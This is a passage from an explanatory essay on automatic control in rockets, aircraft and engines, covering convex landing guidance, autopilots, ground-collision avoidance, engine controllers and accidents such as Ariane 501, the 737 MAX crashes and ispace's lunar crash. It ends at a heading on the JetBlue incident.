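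Besides saving propellant, the second stage is needed to guarantee that an engine could fly the path. The proof that the relaxed solution satisfies the original constraints depends on the objective being to minimise propellant use, so a path from the first stage alone might be one that no engine could fly. Solving in two stages also means that nobody has to decide how many kilograms of propellant a metre of accuracy is worth.

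### Test flights on Xombie

JPL put the method into a program called G-FOLD and tested it on Xombie, a small rocket built by Masten Space Systems that takes off and lands vertically. In the first tests, engineers calculated the paths on the ground, and Xombie followed them over sideways distances of up to 750 metres. *ADAPT demonstrations of onboard large-divert Guidance with a VTVL rocket* (Scharf, Regehr and colleagues, 2014) reports later tests in which the path was calculated on board. In the most demanding flight, the rocket was 290 metres up and moving away from the landing pad when it had to turn towards a point 800 metres away. The computer found a path in about 100 milliseconds, and Xombie followed it to within metres.

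That flight took place on 20 September 2013. JPL's *G-FOLD Diversion Test* (2014) reports a touchdown within 9 inches (23 centimetres) of the target. NASA estimated that, with G-FOLD, a lander like the one that carried the Curiosity rover to Mars could travel six times as far sideways as it could with the software used on that mission.

The engineers knew before the test where they would send the rocket, although its computer received the instruction only in flight. The test is therefore better evidence of how fast and accurate the calculation is than of how the system copes with the unexpected. According to JPL's *Successful Test Flights for Mars Landing Technology*, Xombie made two flights in December 2014 that combined G-FOLD with a camera system for working out its own position, so it relied less on outside help.

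The mathematical guarantee assumes that the lander knows its position and speed exactly. *Divert-feasible lunar landing under navigational uncertainty* (Lishkova, Vinod and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and tightens the limits so that the lander stays within them with a chosen probability. The paper cites recent failures on the Moon as evidence that autonomous landing is still hard.

### What SpaceX has published

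Blackmore moved from JPL to SpaceX, and his 2016 article is the main public account of how the Falcon 9 lands. The rocket's *first stage*, or booster, does most of the lifting and then separates. For a return to the launch site, one burn sends it back towards land, small fins steer it through the air, and a last burn slows it down and shifts it sideways on to the target. At least 99 per cent of landings should fall within 10 metres of the target on a ship and within 30 metres on land. The onboard computer has to find the final path in a fraction of a second. It does this by solving convex optimisation problems, using code that SpaceX generates with a program called CVXGEN.

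The article does not specify which convex problem the Falcon 9 solves. Many people assume, with some grounds, that it is the one from the Mars papers. *Extreme Engineering* (Jackson and Pavone, 2017) introduces Blackmore as a co-inventor of G-FOLD whose team had recently landed a booster. *Convex Optimization-based Trajectory Planning and Control* (Açıkmeşe, 2024) lists SpaceX's rockets among the uses of convex optimisation, but its only source for them is Blackmore's article. That article cites the Mars papers but calls landing on Earth "a very different problem", because the atmosphere is about a hundred times as dense as Mars's and aerodynamic forces dominate. The Falcon 9's use of lossless convexification is therefore an inference, although its use of convex optimisation is published. SpaceX may well also have changed its method since 2016.

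Other engineers have published methods that account for aerodynamic forces. In *Successive Convexification for Real-Time 6-DoF Powered Descent Guidance with State-Triggered Constraints*, Szmuk, Reynolds and Açıkmeşe (2018) start from a rough path, replace the true equations with linear ones that are accurate near it, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat the process around the improved path. Their method includes drag, lift and the rotation of the rocket, and also chooses when to light the engine. In simulation, it took less than 0.7 seconds. However, it no longer guarantees the best path overall, only one that is better than nearby paths.

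*Engineerable Onboard Guidance Based on Successive Convex Programming for Powered Landing* (Zhuo, Song and Liu, 2026) describes a similar method from the Chinese company Galactic Energy. In 500 runs on a flight computer with randomly varied conditions, it found a path every time, in 346 milliseconds at most. According to the paper, replanning every two seconds is usually enough. These runs tested only the computing, without flying a rocket.

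### The landing record

A Falcon 9 booster first landed on 21 December 2015, and one first landed on a ship on 8 April 2016. By 24 August 2026, a single booster had launched and landed 36 times, against an original goal of ten flights, according to Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal* (2026). The next day, SpaceX announced that a booster had landed for the 37th time, the first to do so, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Falcon 9 booster completes its 37th flight and landing* (2026). On 22 November 2026, another booster landed in California after its fourteenth flight, according to iXBT's *SpaceX сократила перерыв между запусками с одной площадки до 32 часов* (2026).

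The whole fleet had made 707 launches by 1 December 2026, 125 of them that year, according to iXBT's *Falcon 9 уходит, а Starship пока не набрала обороты* (2026). That total counts launches since 2010, not landings. The record-holding booster's 37 landings do not give a success rate either, because only a booster that keeps surviving can set the record. Even so, dozens of successful landings by the same booster are hard to attribute to luck.

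Starship, SpaceX's larger rocket, returns to its launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch it. SpaceX first caught the booster in October 2024. *SpaceX successfully catches Starship and makes history* (KIOS, 2026) reports that the company first caught the upper stage on 14 November 2026, after 14 orbits. By then SpaceX had caught boosters three times, but the booster from this flight was lost.

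IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that a low-fuel alarm ended that booster's return burn early, and it was then out of position for a catch. Its guidance system cancelled the catch and steered it out to sea without waiting for a human decision. A SpaceX presenter quoted in IBTimes Australia's *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits* said the booster had followed its safety protocols and protected the launch pad. The computer could meet its designers' standard because they had foreseen that a booster might return out of position.

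Nobody lands Falcon 9 or Starship boosters by hand, so none of these figures is a comparison between the machine and a person. The argument that the machine is better is based on how little time there is to land and how much it has to calculate.

### Apollo

The six Apollo crews that landed on the Moon between 1969 and 1972 used a computer to help them land. Researchers already knew that the landing that uses the least fuel switches between minimum and maximum thrust, and a general solution for the purely vertical case had appeared in 1964. According to Szmuk and colleagues, the Apollo software did not use these results because its designers had a simpler method, polynomial guidance, and judged it close enough to the optimum.

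Polynomial guidance fixes the shape of the path in advance and solves for a few numbers. Take a lander 500 metres up that is falling at 100 m/s, and let its net upward acceleration change at a steady rate. For a chosen flight time, requiring zero height and zero speed at touchdown determines the whole path. If the flight lasts 10 seconds, the acceleration is a constant 10 m/s². If it lasts 20 seconds, the acceleration starts at 12.5 m/s² and ends at −2.5 m/s². This path also meets both requirements, but it goes through the ground after 10 seconds, at 12.5 m/s.

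Apollo's equations were more elaborate, but they too left out such limits, which engineers had to check separately. Blackmore and colleagues report that rejecting the paths that break the limits shrinks, by a factor of ten or more, the region from which a Mars lander can reach its target. A computer with Apollo's capacity could easily evaluate a polynomial, but the convex method needs thousands of times more arithmetic.

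The astronauts took over where the equations were least useful. During the approach, marks on the window showed the commander where the computer was steering the lander, and he could move the landing point with a hand controller. For the last stretch he set the lander's tilt himself, while the computer controlled the throttle to hold the rate of descent he had selected. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong flew past a crater surrounded by boulders to find a smoother place to land.

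The Falcon 9 does not have to choose a landing site, as Armstrong did, because people have built a flat pad or a ship's deck for it and supplied the coordinates. The rocket does all the steering, but people exercised part of the judgement when they prepared the site. Landers for rough ground cannot rely on a prepared site. Lishkova and colleagues' method is for craft that scan the surface for hazards and then quickly check which alternative sites they can still reach.

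### What people supplied, and what the computer supplied

The engineers' share of a modern landing is easier to see when it is set out by part:

| Part | What people supplied before the flight |
|---|---|
| Model | The equations of motion, the engine's propellant consumption and, on Earth, tables of the forces of the air |
| Objective | Least propellant or, if the target is out of reach, least distance and then least propellant |
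| Limits | Minimum and maximum thrust, glide slope, tilt, top speed and available propellant |
| Solver | The relaxation and its proof, the algorithm, the time steps and the required accuracy |
| Surroundings | The landing site, the sensors, and the rules for giving up |

Engineers also make many adjustments that are not visible in the equations. Zhuo and colleagues' method needs a first guess at the flight time, which they recommend finding through extensive testing on the ground. Engineers also have to tune the weights that balance smooth commands against propellant use. The computer cannot change the algorithm's settings in flight.

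The computer supplies the path. From the rocket's current position, speed and mass, it calculates the thrust for each step of the descent, which in Blackmore and colleagues' example means a direction and a strength at 55 points in time. Nobody has to work out that path beforehand. The computer searches through possible flights, which a cruise control doesn't do, and no person could do this in a tenth of a second. In Demski's terms, this search is selection inside control.

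The search covers only the problem as people have written it. When the objective changed from least propellant to least landing error, the old proof no longer applied, and Blackmore and colleagues had to find a new procedure. Adding the pointing limit took another paper and proof, and landing in air required a different method. A pilot would regard all of these as small variations on the same job. If a system is narrow when people have to rework it after each small change to the specification, then rocket guidance is very narrow, and the engineers supplied the general intelligence needed to adapt it each time.

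## Autopilots and engine controllers in service

Autopilots and engine controllers allow a more direct comparison with people than rocket landings do, because pilots held altitudes, landed in poor visibility and managed engines by hand for decades before machines took over much of that work.

### Holding an altitude

An autopilot that holds an altitude can use the cruise-control rule with one more term:

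a = kₚe + kᵢ∫e dt + k_d·(de/dt)

Here e is the set altitude minus the measured one, and a is the vertical acceleration that the autopilot commands. Engineers call this *three-term control*, or PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control. The new term responds to how fast the error is changing. An aircraft needs it because lift affects altitude only indirectly. More lift accelerates the aircraft upwards, which builds up a climb, which then changes the altitude.

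Suppose that an aircraft is flying level 10 metres below its set altitude, and that kₚ is 0.04 m/s² for each metre of error. With the error term alone, the aircraft accelerates upwards until it reaches the set altitude, which it passes at 2 m/s. It ends up 10 metres too high, comes down again, and repeats this every 31 seconds for as long as the autopilot is on. Adding a rate term, with k_d at 0.4 m/s² for each metre per second, stops the swinging:

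| Time | Below set altitude | Climb rate | Error term | Rate term | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 m | 0 m/s | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 m/s² |
| 5 s | 7.4 m | 0.74 m/s | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0 m/s² |
| 15 s | 2.0 m | 0.30 m/s | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.04 m/s² |

Within five seconds, the autopilot has stopped accelerating the aircraft upwards, although most of the altitude error remains. It then slows the climb, and after 30 seconds the aircraft is less than 20 centimetres from the set altitude.

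The accumulated error corrects for constant disturbances, as it does in a car. If a misaligned sensor makes the aircraft deliver 0.2 m/s² less than the autopilot commands, the other two terms alone leave it flying 5 metres too low. With kᵢ at 0.002, the integral term grows until it supplies all of the missing 0.2 m/s², and the aircraft returns to the correct height.

The rule is about a century old. Bissell's *History of automatic control* credits Nicolas Minorsky's analysis of ship steering in the 1920s with clarifying how it works. Minorsky had studied how experienced helmsmen steer, so the rule partly describes what skilled people do. Factories were using it by the 1930s. *Development of the PID controller* (Bennett, 1993) describes how industry had come to want records of temperatures, pressures and flows in food, chemical and steel plants. The recording instruments measured the plant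 continuously, which is half of a controller's job.

### Loops inside loops, and gains that change

Autopilots use layered control loops to turn a commanded acceleration into a movement of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The output of the altitude loop becomes the set point of a faster loop that controls the aircraft's pitch, and the output of the pitch loop becomes the set point of an even faster loop that controls the elevator's angle. A navigation computer may supply the target altitude.

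Designers make each loop several times faster than the one around it so they can design the outer loop as if the inner one responded instantly. If a gust tips the nose up, the pitch loop corrects it before the altitude changes noticeably. The layers also give designers a convenient place to set limits, such as a maximum bank angle.

Gains that suit one airspeed do not suit another. The force on a control surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so an elevator deflection at 175 m/s produces 6.25 times the force it does at 70 m/s in the same air. In the crossover model, a loop with a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second and a delay of 0.15 seconds is stable because the product of the two is 0.3, far below the limit of about 1.57. Increasing the loop's gain by a factor of 6.25 raises the product to 1.9, which makes the loop unstable.

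Engineers solve this problem with *gain scheduling*. They tune the controller separately at many combinations of speed and height and store the resulting gains in a table, which the autopilot consults as it flies. The autopilot does not learn anything about the aircraft in doing this, although the result can resemble the way a pilot adapts to a different aircraft. It depends on a correct airspeed reading, and when the readings disagree it may disconnect, as it did on Air France flight 447.

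Car makers also use gain scheduling. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Success Stories* (2019) describes stability systems, which keep a car from skidding, as collections of gain-scheduled controllers that engineers calibrate through extensive simulation and track tests. These systems use rules of thumb to determine when each subsystem acts and which one may use a shared part. Adding new sensors and actuators to such a system is hard.

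### Landing without a pilot's hands

An automatic landing begins with the aircraft following a radio beam that slopes down to the runway at about 3 degrees. Gains have to change with distance here too, because the receiver measures the aircraft's deviation from the beam as an angle. A deviation of 0.1 degrees is about 17 metres at 10 kilometres, but only 1.7 metres at 1 kilometre. An autopilot with a constant gain would therefore correct ten times too strongly near the runway, or ten times too weakly far out.

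Following the beam all the way down would mean hitting the runway hard. At 70 m/s, an aircraft on a 3-degree slope descends at 3.7 m/s. Shortly before touchdown, the autopilot starts the *flare*, in which the nose comes up and the descent slows. A simple flare law uses the height h from a radio altimeter:

descent rate = (h + b)/τ

If b were zero, the descent would slow in proportion to the remaining height and, in theory, the aircraft would never touch down. The designers therefore aim at a level b below the runway. For a flare that begins at 15 metres and ends in a touchdown at 0.6 m/s, τ has to be 4.9 seconds and b 2.9 metres. The flare then lasts 8.9 seconds and covers about 620 metres. An altimeter that reads only 30 centimetres too high makes the aircraft touch down about 28 metres early, so the accuracy of the landing depends heavily on the instruments.

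Automatic landing worked before digital flight computers. In 1957, a US Navy F3D landed automatically on the aircraft carrier Antietam. *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft* (Schoenman and Doniger, 1965) describes a system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified for an airliner. It combined an autopilot with an automatic throttle, separate units for the approach and the flare, and equipment that monitored the rest. A patent by Dommasch (1971), *Automatic Landing System*, proposed a simple and cheap alternative that controlled altitude with the throttle and speed with the elevator. Most autopilots on a landing approach control altitude with the elevator and speed with the throttle. Engineers can divide these tasks among the controls in more than one way, and they choose the division in advance.

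Most official figures for touchdown accuracy are requirements. An FAA standard from 1971 required about 95 per cent of automatic touchdowns to fall within a stretch of runway 1,500 feet (457 metres) long and within 27 feet (8 metres) of the centreline. Later criteria for landing in fog allow a touchdown less than 200 feet or more than 2,700 feet past the start of the runway no more than once in a million landings.

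No manufacturer can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million landings by flying. A hundred flawless test landings would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Manufacturers therefore rely on simulations, which engineers check against a much smaller number of flights. The resulting estimate covers only the winds, runways and instrument errors that the engineers put into the simulation.

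### Taking over at the last moment

The autopilot flies when the pilot has handed over control. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter stays in the background, often for entire flights, and takes control only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

The F-16's collision-avoidance system uses a digital map of the terrain and the aircraft's position and velocity (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). Its computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a standard recovery, rolling upright and pulling up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The system does nothing while that path clears the terrain, and flies the recovery when hardly any margin remains. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it differed from earlier systems by basing this decision on the calculated time to impact.

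A rough calculation shows why a fixed minimum height would not work. If the roll and the build-up of the pull take 1.5 seconds, an F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 250 m/s loses 188 metres in that time. The 5 g pull then bends its path into an arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres, and the aircraft loses another 213 metres before it levels out. The recovery therefore has to start about 400 metres up. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it has to start at about 1,120 metres. Starting every recovery at 400 metres would be far too late for the steeper dive. Starting every recovery at 1,120 metres would interrupt a great deal of normal flying, since fighter pilots often fly low on purpose.

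Pilots can override the system or start a similar recovery themselves by pressing a button. The Aviationist's *F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2015) describes a demonstration flight in which the pilot pressed the button while the aircraft was upside down and diving at about 30 degrees. The computer rolled the aircraft through 180 degrees and pulled up.

The prediction covers only one manoeuvre, and a pilot facing the end of a valley might prefer to turn. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) examines a version that considers more than one escape path. Waiting until the last moment also makes interventions rare, which leaves fewer chances for a wrong one. A computer that takes control because of false information can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, as the 737 MAX crashes showed.

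Before the Air Force adopted the system, its research laboratory flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and, according to Air Combat Command, no failures. An analyst named Mapes had calculated that each dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft. The Air Force began fielding it in September 2014, and more than 600 F-16s had it by 2016. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy is about to install it on two of its own aircraft types.

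The counts of pilots and aircraft saved vary slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch repeated the manufacturer's figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would also get the system. She may have been using an older count.

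Every such count involves a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. The same uncertainty applies to crashes of aircraft without the system. Two men died in 2001 when their jet flew into the ground, and Air Force Reserve Command quotes a squadron commander who believes the system could have saved them.

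Two incidents in 2020 are much clearer. Popular Science reports that both pilots had lost consciousness under high g-forces when the system took over, at about 2,600 feet (790 metres) in one case and 4,000 feet (1,220 metres) in the other. Both came round during the pull-up and helped to complete it. The system almost certainly saved them, but it did so by acting while they were unconscious, and a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was could have flown the same recovery.

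The twelve saves also do not give a success rate, because the count leaves out flying hours and any crashes the system failed to prevent. Controlled flight into terrain, where a working aircraft hits the ground, accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. If so, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The saves are consistent with this claim but cannot confirm the 98 per cent figure.

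### Fuel, air and spark

Engines contain much faster control loops than aircraft do. A petrol engine needs about 14.7 grams of air to burn each gram of fuel completely. Near this ratio, the catalytic converter in the exhaust can remove carbon monoxide, unburnt fuel and nitrogen oxides together. With too much fuel, it fails to remove the first two, and with too much air, it fails to remove the nitrogen oxides.

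If a cylinder draws in 0.3 grams of air, the controller should inject about 20 milligrams of fuel. It estimates the air from other measurements, and the estimate may be wrong by several per cent. If an oxygen sensor in the exhaust detects leftover oxygen, the engine is getting too little fuel, so the controller slowly increases the injection until the sensor's signal switches, and then slowly reduces it. This keeps the mixture close to the right value, and the average correction shows how wrong the estimate was. Many controllers store that correction for the next time the engine runs at the same speed and load.

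This feedback can easily be as slow as a person's reactions. At an idle speed of 700 revolutions per minute (rpm), a four-stroke cycle takes 0.17 seconds, and the exhaust then has to travel to the sensor. The controller compensates by calculating the fuel from the estimated air before each injection and using the sensor only to correct the calculation. Cook's survey of engine control discusses where this gets difficult, such as cold starts, sudden changes in fuelling and differences between cylinders. A tutorial by Sun, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and Ford, has separate sections on ordinary fuel injection, direct injection, diesel and turbocharged engines, because each needs its own model.

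Spark timing has to be far more precise. The mixture takes time to burn, so the spark has to come before the piston reaches the top of its stroke. Up to a point, an earlier spark produces more torque. A spark that comes too early can cause *knock*, in which the last of the mixture explodes by itself, and heavy knock can damage the engine. The best timing is often just short of knock, and it shifts with the fuel, the temperature and the load.

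The controller adjusts the spark timing by trial and error. A sensor on the engine block detects the vibration of a knock. After each knock the controller delays the spark, and after each quiet cycle it moves the spark slightly earlier. If it delays the spark by 2 degrees of crankshaft rotation each time and regains 0.02 degrees per quiet cycle, the engine settles at about one knock per hundred cycles. Engineers set that rate by choosing the sizes of the two adjustments.

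At 6,000 rpm, the crankshaft turns 100 times a second, which is 36,000 degrees a second or 36 degrees per millisecond. To place the spark within one degree, the controller must be accurate to

1/36 ms ≈ 28 microseconds

The crankshaft turns 20 times in 0.2 seconds, a typical human delay, so no driver could fire the sparks by hand. Drivers never had to, even in early cars. In a Ford Model T, a rotating contact geared to the engine triggered each spark, and the driver set how early it came with a lever on the steering column. The contact needed no clock, because it turned with the engine. Later cars replaced the lever with spinning weights and a vacuum capsule that adjusted the timing for speed and load. The computer's 28 microseconds are therefore a poor measure of its lead over people. Its advantage over a driver with a lever is that it can check for knock after every combustion and adjust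 the timing all day.

### An engine computer made of cams and oil

Germany's Focke-Wulf 190 fighter, which entered service in 1941, had a BMW 801 engine controlled by a hydraulic and mechanical unit called the *Kommandogerät*. The pilot chose the power with one lever, and the unit set the boost pressure (the pressure of the air going into the cylinders), fuel mixture, propeller speed and spark timing. It also changed the gear of the supercharger, the pump that supplies the air. In many other fighters of the time, the pilot had separate levers for at least the throttle and the propeller.

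Sealed capsules expanded or contracted as air pressure changed, and oil pressure moved the controls. Engineers had worked out which settings belonged together and built those relations into cams and linkages. A cam's shape does the same job as a stored table of gains or settings, so this was a mechanical form of scheduling.

The unit is a problem for the view that competence at such a job is a sign of progress towards general intelligence. It coordinated several variables at once, faster and more consistently than a busy pilot could, with no program and nothing resembling thought. *Control*, a survey of the field's history, dates the emergence of automatic control as a separate discipline to the middle of the 20th century, so BMW's engineers had no settled theory to work from, but they understood the engine and could test it for as long as they needed.

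The example concerns old machines, and digital controllers have since become much more capable in the jobs they can coordinate. But if either cams or software can do the same job, a machine's success at that job is weak evidence about how it would perform on a different one.

### Choosing among limits

A jet engine's controller must keep the engine within several limits that can conflict with the pilot's request for thrust. If fuel flow rises too quickly, the airflow through the compressor can break down, causing a surge. Too much fuel for too long overheats the turbine, and too little can put out the flame. In *full-authority digital engine control* (FADEC), a computer alone sets the fuel flow, with no mechanical backup. The Pratt & Whitney PW2037, which entered service on the Boeing 757 in 1984, was the first airliner engine with FADEC.

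The usual method is simple. One part of the program calculates the fuel flow that would deliver the requested thrust. Others calculate the highest flow that each upper limit allows at that moment. The computer takes the smallest of all these numbers, and then checks that it is not below the minimum that keeps the flame alight. With invented figures, a pilot's demand for full thrust might look like this:

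| Fuel flow, kg/s | At first | Three seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the requested thrust | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Allowed by the surge limit | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Allowed by the temperature limit | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Allowed by the shaft-speed limit | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Minimum to keep the flame alight | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| **Command** | **0.70** | **1.05** |

The surge limit applies first and the temperature limit later. The pilot can push the lever all the way forward without watching either. A careful flight engineer could respect the same limits, but only by moving the lever slowly, watching the gauges and keeping a wider margin for error than the computer needs.

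This procedure repeatedly picks the smallest number, without making a plan. The designers must decide beforehand what happens when limits conflict.

### Planning a second ahead

*Model predictive control* (MPC) replaces such rules with a search. At each step, the controller starts from the measured state of the plant and uses a model to predict how different sequences of commands would turn out over a short period. It finds the sequence that minimises a cost, such as

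Σ(torque error)² + w·Σ(change in command)²

while keeping every command and every predicted value within its limits. The weight w sets how much smoothness matters. The controller carries out only the first command of the sequence, measures again and repeats the whole calculation. A rocket that keeps replanning its descent does much the same.

Prediction helps when some engine controls act faster than others. A turbocharger uses exhaust gas to pump more air into the engine, but takes a moment to speed up. Closing the wastegate, a valve that lets exhaust bypass the turbocharger, therefore raises the torque only after a delay, while the throttle acts much sooner. A controller that predicts both effects can start closing the wastegate early and use the throttle to keep the torque from overshooting later.

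Researchers simulated predictive control of the fuel mixture in 1998 and of idle speed in 1999. Mass production took about two more decades. *Model Predictive Control of Turbocharged Gasoline Engines for Mass Production* (2018) describes a system by General Motors and the software company ODYS, scheduled for production from 2018, that coordinates the throttle, wastegate and valve timing to deliver a requested torque. *Supervisory Model Predictive Control of a Powertrain with a Continuously Variable Transmission* (2018) describes a companion system that chooses the gear ratio and engine torque together and optimises fuel economy while the car is moving.

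Both systems switch between several linear models as operating conditions change. Engineers fitted these models to test data. This is gain scheduling again, but the table holds whole predictive controllers instead of single gains. A linear model and a cost function of this form also keep each optimisation problem small and convex, so a computer in an ordinary car can solve it.

Unlike a cruise control, an MPC controller counts as an optimiser under the strict definition in the essay on mesa-optimisation. Its search makes it better at handling limits and easier to redesign, but not more general in use. The General Motors controller cannot add an objective, and it needs new models for a different engine.

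### Engine shutdowns and the flight engineer

Modern jet engines hardly ever stop in flight. Under US rules, how far a twin-engined airliner may fly from the nearest suitable airport depends on the worldwide shutdown record of its engines. For routes up to 180 minutes away, the limit is one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. Beyond 180 minutes, it is one per 100,000 hours. An engine that flies 4,000 hours a year would take 25 years to fly 100,000 hours.

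The dates do not fit well with the idea that computer control made engines reliable enough for long flights over water. When TWA began the first flights under the 120-minute rule in 1985, its Boeing 767s had engines with hydromechanical fuel controls, which an electronic unit only trimmed. The Boeing 757 allows a nearly direct comparison, since airlines could buy it with the fully digital PW2037 or with a Rolls-Royce engine that still had a hydromechanical governor. Regulators cleared the Rolls-Royce version for long flights over water several years before the other one. This does not show that digital control was worse, because the two engines differed in much more than their controllers. An engine's shutdown rate also depends on its bearings, blades, seals and maintenance.

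The disappearance of the flight engineer raises a similar difficulty. For decades, large airliners carried a third crew member who looked after the engines, fuel, electricity and hydraulics. In 1981, a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets without a flight engineer. Earlier models of the Boeing 747, in service since 1970, had needed one, but the 747-400 entered service in 1989 with only two pilots.

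Automation made two-pilot crews possible on the largest aircraft. Computers took over monitoring the gauges and much of the switching, and new displays showed the pilots only what needed attention. Yet the smaller Douglas DC-9 and Boeing 737 had been designed for two pilots in the 1960s, long before digital engine control. Jet engines are also simpler to manage than the large piston engines that had kept earlier flight engineers busy. Part of the flight engineer's job was never automated and passed to the two pilots, who must work out what is wrong and what to do about it when several systems fail together.

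Airlines and manufacturers also choose which situations to automate. The Airbus A320's crosswind limit for automatic landings is 20 knots, whereas Airbus's test pilots have landed it by hand in crosswinds of 33 knots with gusts of up to 38. In thick fog, the rules generally require the automatic system, and fog tends to come with light winds. Crews fly most other landings by hand, including the gusty ones. If automatic landings are smoother on average, that is partly because pilots take over on the days when a smooth landing is hardest.

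## Accidents outside the design conditions

Engineers set a crosswind limit for automatic landings because they foresaw that danger, but many accidents start with a condition for which nobody thought to set a limit.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the loss to one number in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

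Ariane 5 had two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one in reserve. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running after lift-off so that a late hold in the countdown would not delay the launch by 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers preferred not to change software that worked.

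The routine calculated a value related to horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 did, and after about 37 seconds the value was too large to convert. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large safety margin.

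The error destroyed the rocket only because of how the system responded to it. The specification required each unit to shut down after any such error so that the other could take over, but the reserve unit had already shut down for the same reason, one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and the air tore it apart.

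The Board criticised a habit of preparing only for random hardware failures. A spare unit protects against a broken part, but not against a design error that both units share. Nobody could have stepped in during the two seconds or so between the shutdown and the break-up. A ground test with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the fault years earlier, but the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the units' specification. In 1992, they also decided to use simulated units instead of real ones in the full system tests.

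### Wrong readings and right ones

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea soon after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 181 passengers and eight crew (World of Aviation, 2019). The aircraft had an automatic system called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too large. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes MCAS as relying on one sensor, which was faulty. The system therefore kept pushing the nose down even though the aircraft's attitude was fine.

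In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. Investigators found that the assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect, as AirlineRatings reports in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The pilots took longer and could not diagnose a system that Boeing had not told them about. The captain countered the system more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough.

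The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim (the motor that moves the tail) and flew on to Jakarta. Their log entry was incomplete, and the mechanics did not find the fault.

Albright (2019), a pilot who writes about accidents, worries that blaming the design hides a need for better pilot training. The previous crew's success gives that view some support. However, Boeing had already told pilots about MCAS when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The flight's crew did switch off the trim motor, but they could not adjust the tail by hand at that speed, so they switched the motor back on.

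Software can also fail by rejecting correct sensor readings. In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land a craft on the Moon. As the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, the ground below dropped by about three kilometres, and its laser rangefinder correctly measured the change. Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129* that the software filtered out abrupt changes in altitude to protect the lander against a failed sensor. It rejected the rangefinder's readings from then on, and SpaceNews reported that the lander's computer estimated its altitude as zero when it was still five kilometres up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. A fall from five kilometres in lunar gravity ends at about 127 metres per second.

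The design suited the site ispace first chose. Deccan Herald reports that this was a flat plain, and that ispace moved the landing to the crater after completing the design. ispace (2023) acknowledged that its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain along the new route. The Ariane 5 failure was similar, in that engineers kept software that suited a different flight path.

ispace's second landing attempt, in June 2025, failed for a different reason. Its engineers concluded that the rangefinder had delivered valid readings far too late, so the lander could not slow down in time. They suspected a problem with the rangefinder itself or with its operating conditions. ispace investigated both landings itself.

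No fixed rule about trusting a sensor would have prevented both the Lion Air crash and the first ispace crash. A filter like the lander's, which rejected surprising readings, might have stopped MCAS, but the lander needed to accept one. Designers can compare several sensors, as Boeing now does with MCAS, but a disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. An astronaut looking out of the lander's window would have seen that the ground was still far away. That advantage would have come partly from another source of information and only partly from better judgement.

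### The JetBlue incident and the recall

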